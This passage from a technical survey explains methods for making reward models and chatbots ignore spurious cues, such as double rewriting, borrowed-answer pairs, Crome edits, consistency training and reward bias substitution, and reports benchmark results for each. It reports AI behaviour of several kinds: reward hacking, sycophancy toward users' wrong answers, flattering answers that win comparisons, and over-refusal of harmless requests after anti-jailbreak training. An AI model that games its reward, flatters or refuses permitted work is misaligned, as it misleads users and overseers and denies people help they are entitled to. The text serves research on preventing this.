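$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, Y(1)) - R(x, Y(0))\big].$$

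R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute.

The language model often changes other things too. To test for this, the researchers chose an attribute that shouldn't matter: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that begin with a vowel. The table shows one of these reviews as GPT-4o rewrites it twice.

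| Version | Opening | Begins with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, and those corrections account for the difference. Both rewrites are free of typos, and comparing them gives an effect of zero.

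If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y with the attribute set to w, the estimate for an answer that has the attribute is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For an answer without the attribute, the procedure adds it and then removes it. Correcting typos lowers the estimate in one group and raises it in the other, so the errors from single rewrites would cancel on average if both groups were the same size and had equally many typos. Here only one group had typos, so the errors did not cancel.

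Double rewriting assumes that unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions and don't accumulate. The first assumption fails if GPT-4o adds detail only when making a review more positive, and the second fails if every rewrite makes the text slightly longer. The method also assumes that these changes and the attribute contribute separately to the score. If a reward model penalised an initial vowel only in messy text, comparing two tidy versions would miss the effect.

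As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites became more negative. On real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing averages did. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. RATE only measures a reward model, so it has no training loss. Reber and colleagues note that it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the scores would behave.

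### Moving answers to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, train a more robust reward model without rewriting any answers. They take two answers to one prompt and combine them with four answers borrowed from other prompts. If only one answer in a pair belongs to the prompt, it wins. If neither does, the pair is a tie. Their model reads both answers and estimates the probability p that the first is better. With a target t of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, the log loss is

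$$-\,t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p).$$

Each original pair produces eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. In the pairs with a winner, every answer wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts, so its length, bold text and opening phrase appear in the winning answer as often as in the losing one. Label-flipping edits produce the same balance, but here the researchers change the question instead of the answer.

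The researchers started with 700,000 pairs and added only new ones that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence, for a total of 2.4 million. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell by 4 on reasoning. The researchers also planted a spurious attribute by starting 10% of the preferred training answers with "Sure, here is the response:". When they used the reward models to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, the model trained with borrowed answers chose answers with this phrase less often.

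### Editing the quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that trains reward models on edited answers. A language model lists attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy, then improves a weak answer or worsens a strong one on one attribute at a time. Crome labels the better version as preferred. Improving an answer's clarity may also make it longer, so Crome also pairs the same two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, to discourage the reward model from favoring length itself.

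If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The published formula has the wrong sign before the second sum and would reward large score differences between tied answers. With the correct sign, the bracketed part adds 0.69 to the loss for a tie when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points, if λ is 1 as in the experiments.

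The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open language model.

| Training data | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| With borrowed answers (RRM) | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| With edited answers (Crome) | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

These gains could come from the knowledge of what makes an answer good that Gemini 2.0 Flash brings to the edits, rather than from ignoring irrelevant cues. reWordBench is a more direct test, because it changes the wording or formatting of RewardBench examples without changing their meaning. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of the benchmark's 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. When a smaller open model made the edits, Crome scored 67.9% on reWordBench,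 compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

Under both methods, a reward model could still learn to choose the answer that fits the question when only one does, predict a tie when neither does, and prefer the longer answer when both do. This rule fits all the pairs with borrowed answers, and it also helps predict people's choices in the original pairs if they tended to choose longer answers.

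In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) target five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They add training pairs in which both answers are relevant, and they mark the one with more of the attribute as worse. On test pairs for these attributes, reward models disagreed with most human judges 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, and their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. Marking such answers as worse instead of tied could overcorrect, because people sometimes prefer them. In a sample of the original training data, when only one of two answers used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

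### Training a chatbot to ignore a user's guess

Chatbots can also learn directly to ignore a cue. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it responds to the same prompt without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Their prompts are multiple-choice questions, and the cue is a user's preference for a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

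In the first version, *bias-augmented consistency training*, the model answers the clean prompt and then trains on that answer as the target for the prompt with the cue:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\log P_\theta\big(y_{\text{clean}} \mid p_{\text{cue}}\big).$$

Nobody has to supply the correct answer. The second version applies a consistency penalty to the model's internal activations h, averaged over layers l and over the positions t in the text that both prompts share at the end:

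$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{t,l}(p_{\text{cue}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where h⁰ stands for the activations before training. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong answer on new questions.

| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
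| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Gemini, the strongest of these models, had less room to improve. Its accuracy on questions without a cue fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1% with matched outputs and 87.8% with matched activations. The targets need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from the older GPT-3.5 instead, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4%.

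They also used the method against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusal. Matching outputs cut the success rate of these attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, which included some kinds of jailbreak absent from training. But on another test, Gemini went from answering 98.1% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones to answering 73.1%.

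### Cues that were not in the training data

Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy on new questions, but with the same kind of cue they had trained on. In an earlier study, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 only on prompts with a suggested answer, then tested it on eight other cues. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model trained on its own answers to prompts without cues.

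| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training transferred to most of the new cues, but it worked less well for arguments and did not work for answer order, which adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. Training on many paraphrases of the suggestion also helped. It reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% when Chua and colleagues used only one wording.

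*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on the same data, using models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. All four reduced the effect of the trained cue, but they reduced the effect of five other types of cue by less. In the larger model, training to match outputs hardly changed the effect of those five types.

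The methods' success also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question, and when the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. Training the output-matching method with cues in four positions made it work on cues at the end too, but for the larger model it halved the method's effect on cues at the front.

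Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring every suggestion. The model therefore also discards real evidence from users who have information it lacks. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that took into account whether the suggestion was correct, but these mostly weakened the whole effect instead of making the model more selective.

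Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models that already had unwanted habits. The training suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but made sycophantic models more sycophantic. They suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a consistent pattern of behaviour. In their experiments, the labels that a smaller and a larger model gave to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

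### Optimising against an edited reward model

A chatbot trained to get high scores from a reward model will produce more of whatever raises those scores, including cues the edits missed. Even so, reward models trained with added examples have led to better chatbots. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues. The others come from a survey in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which includes a counterfactual augmentation method by Kim and colleagues (2026). "Best of 8" means that the reward model picked one of eight answers, while the last three rows involved further training of the chatbot. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

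| Method and optimisation | Ordinary reward model | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| RRM, best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| RRM, best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| RRM, preference training | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Crome, preference training | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 19.0% | 37.2% |

RRM's advantage grew from 11 to 22 points as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64. We would expect it to shrink if a wider search mainly found new cues to exploit. Much of RRM's gain after preference training may come from correcting for length, since a method that did only that reached 48.3%.

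These win rates depend on the judge, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges preferred the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. A chatbot that has learned to flatter could therefore win more comparisons without giving better answers.

Removing one cue can also increase the use of another. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from reward models, a penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour. The best chatbot under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e<sup>R/β</sup>. If the features of the starting answers are normally distributed with covariance Σ, and the reward gives them weights w, their averages shift by

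$$\frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}.$$

Suppose longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model gives length a weight of 0.6 and confidence a weight of 0.2, with both features measured in standard deviations, and β is 1. Training then makes answers 0.5 standard deviations longer and 0.1 less confident. If perfect edits reduce the weight on length to zero, training makes answers 0.2 standard deviations more confident, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. On a fixed set of answers, the reward model would appear only to have lost its length bias.

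Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They produced it in a real chatbot by penalizing length instead of using edited examples. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Edited examples labelled as ties may have smaller side effects, because they only aim to remove the reward for long answers, whereas a penalty rewards short ones.

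The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed test set can rule out such a substitution. The same reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another, depending on how each behaved before training. They surveyed 30 methods for reducing bias in reward models or preference training, including RRM, Crome and the method by Kim and colleagues. None of the 30 studies measured enough other cues after optimisation to show that the chatbot hadn't started to exploit them. Of these cues, the RRM study measured only length, and the Crome study measured only length and refusals of harmless requests. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more different starting chatbots.

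Developers can also use the search to find new training examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for answers that exploit a reward model's errors and adds them to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and reinforcement learning with them produced better chatbots.
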